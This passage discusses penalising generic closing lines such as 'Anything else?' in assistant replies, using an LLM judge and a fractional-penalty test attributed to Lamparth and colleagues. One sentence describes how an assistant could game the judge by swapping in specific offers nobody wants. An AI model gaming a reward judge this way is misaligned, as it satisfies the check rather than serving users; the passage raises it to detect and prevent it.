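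A narrower penalty would apply only when the assistant has finished the task and its closing line could end any reply. An LLM judge could check both conditions, though it would sometimes mistake a useful offer for a generic one. Even if the judge were accurate, the assistant could avoid the penalty by replacing "Anything else?" with specific offers that nobody wants. Measuring how often users accept its offers would help to detect this.

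If a penalty lowers the quality of replies, Lamparth and colleagues suggest retraining with a fraction of the penalty. If some fraction improves quality compared with no penalty, the full penalty was too strong. If no fraction helps, the penalty has removed something useful. A developer should run this test separately for check-ins, closing offers and generic closing questions, since a penalty that improves replies by removing "Anything else?" could make them worse by removing an offer to finish the task.
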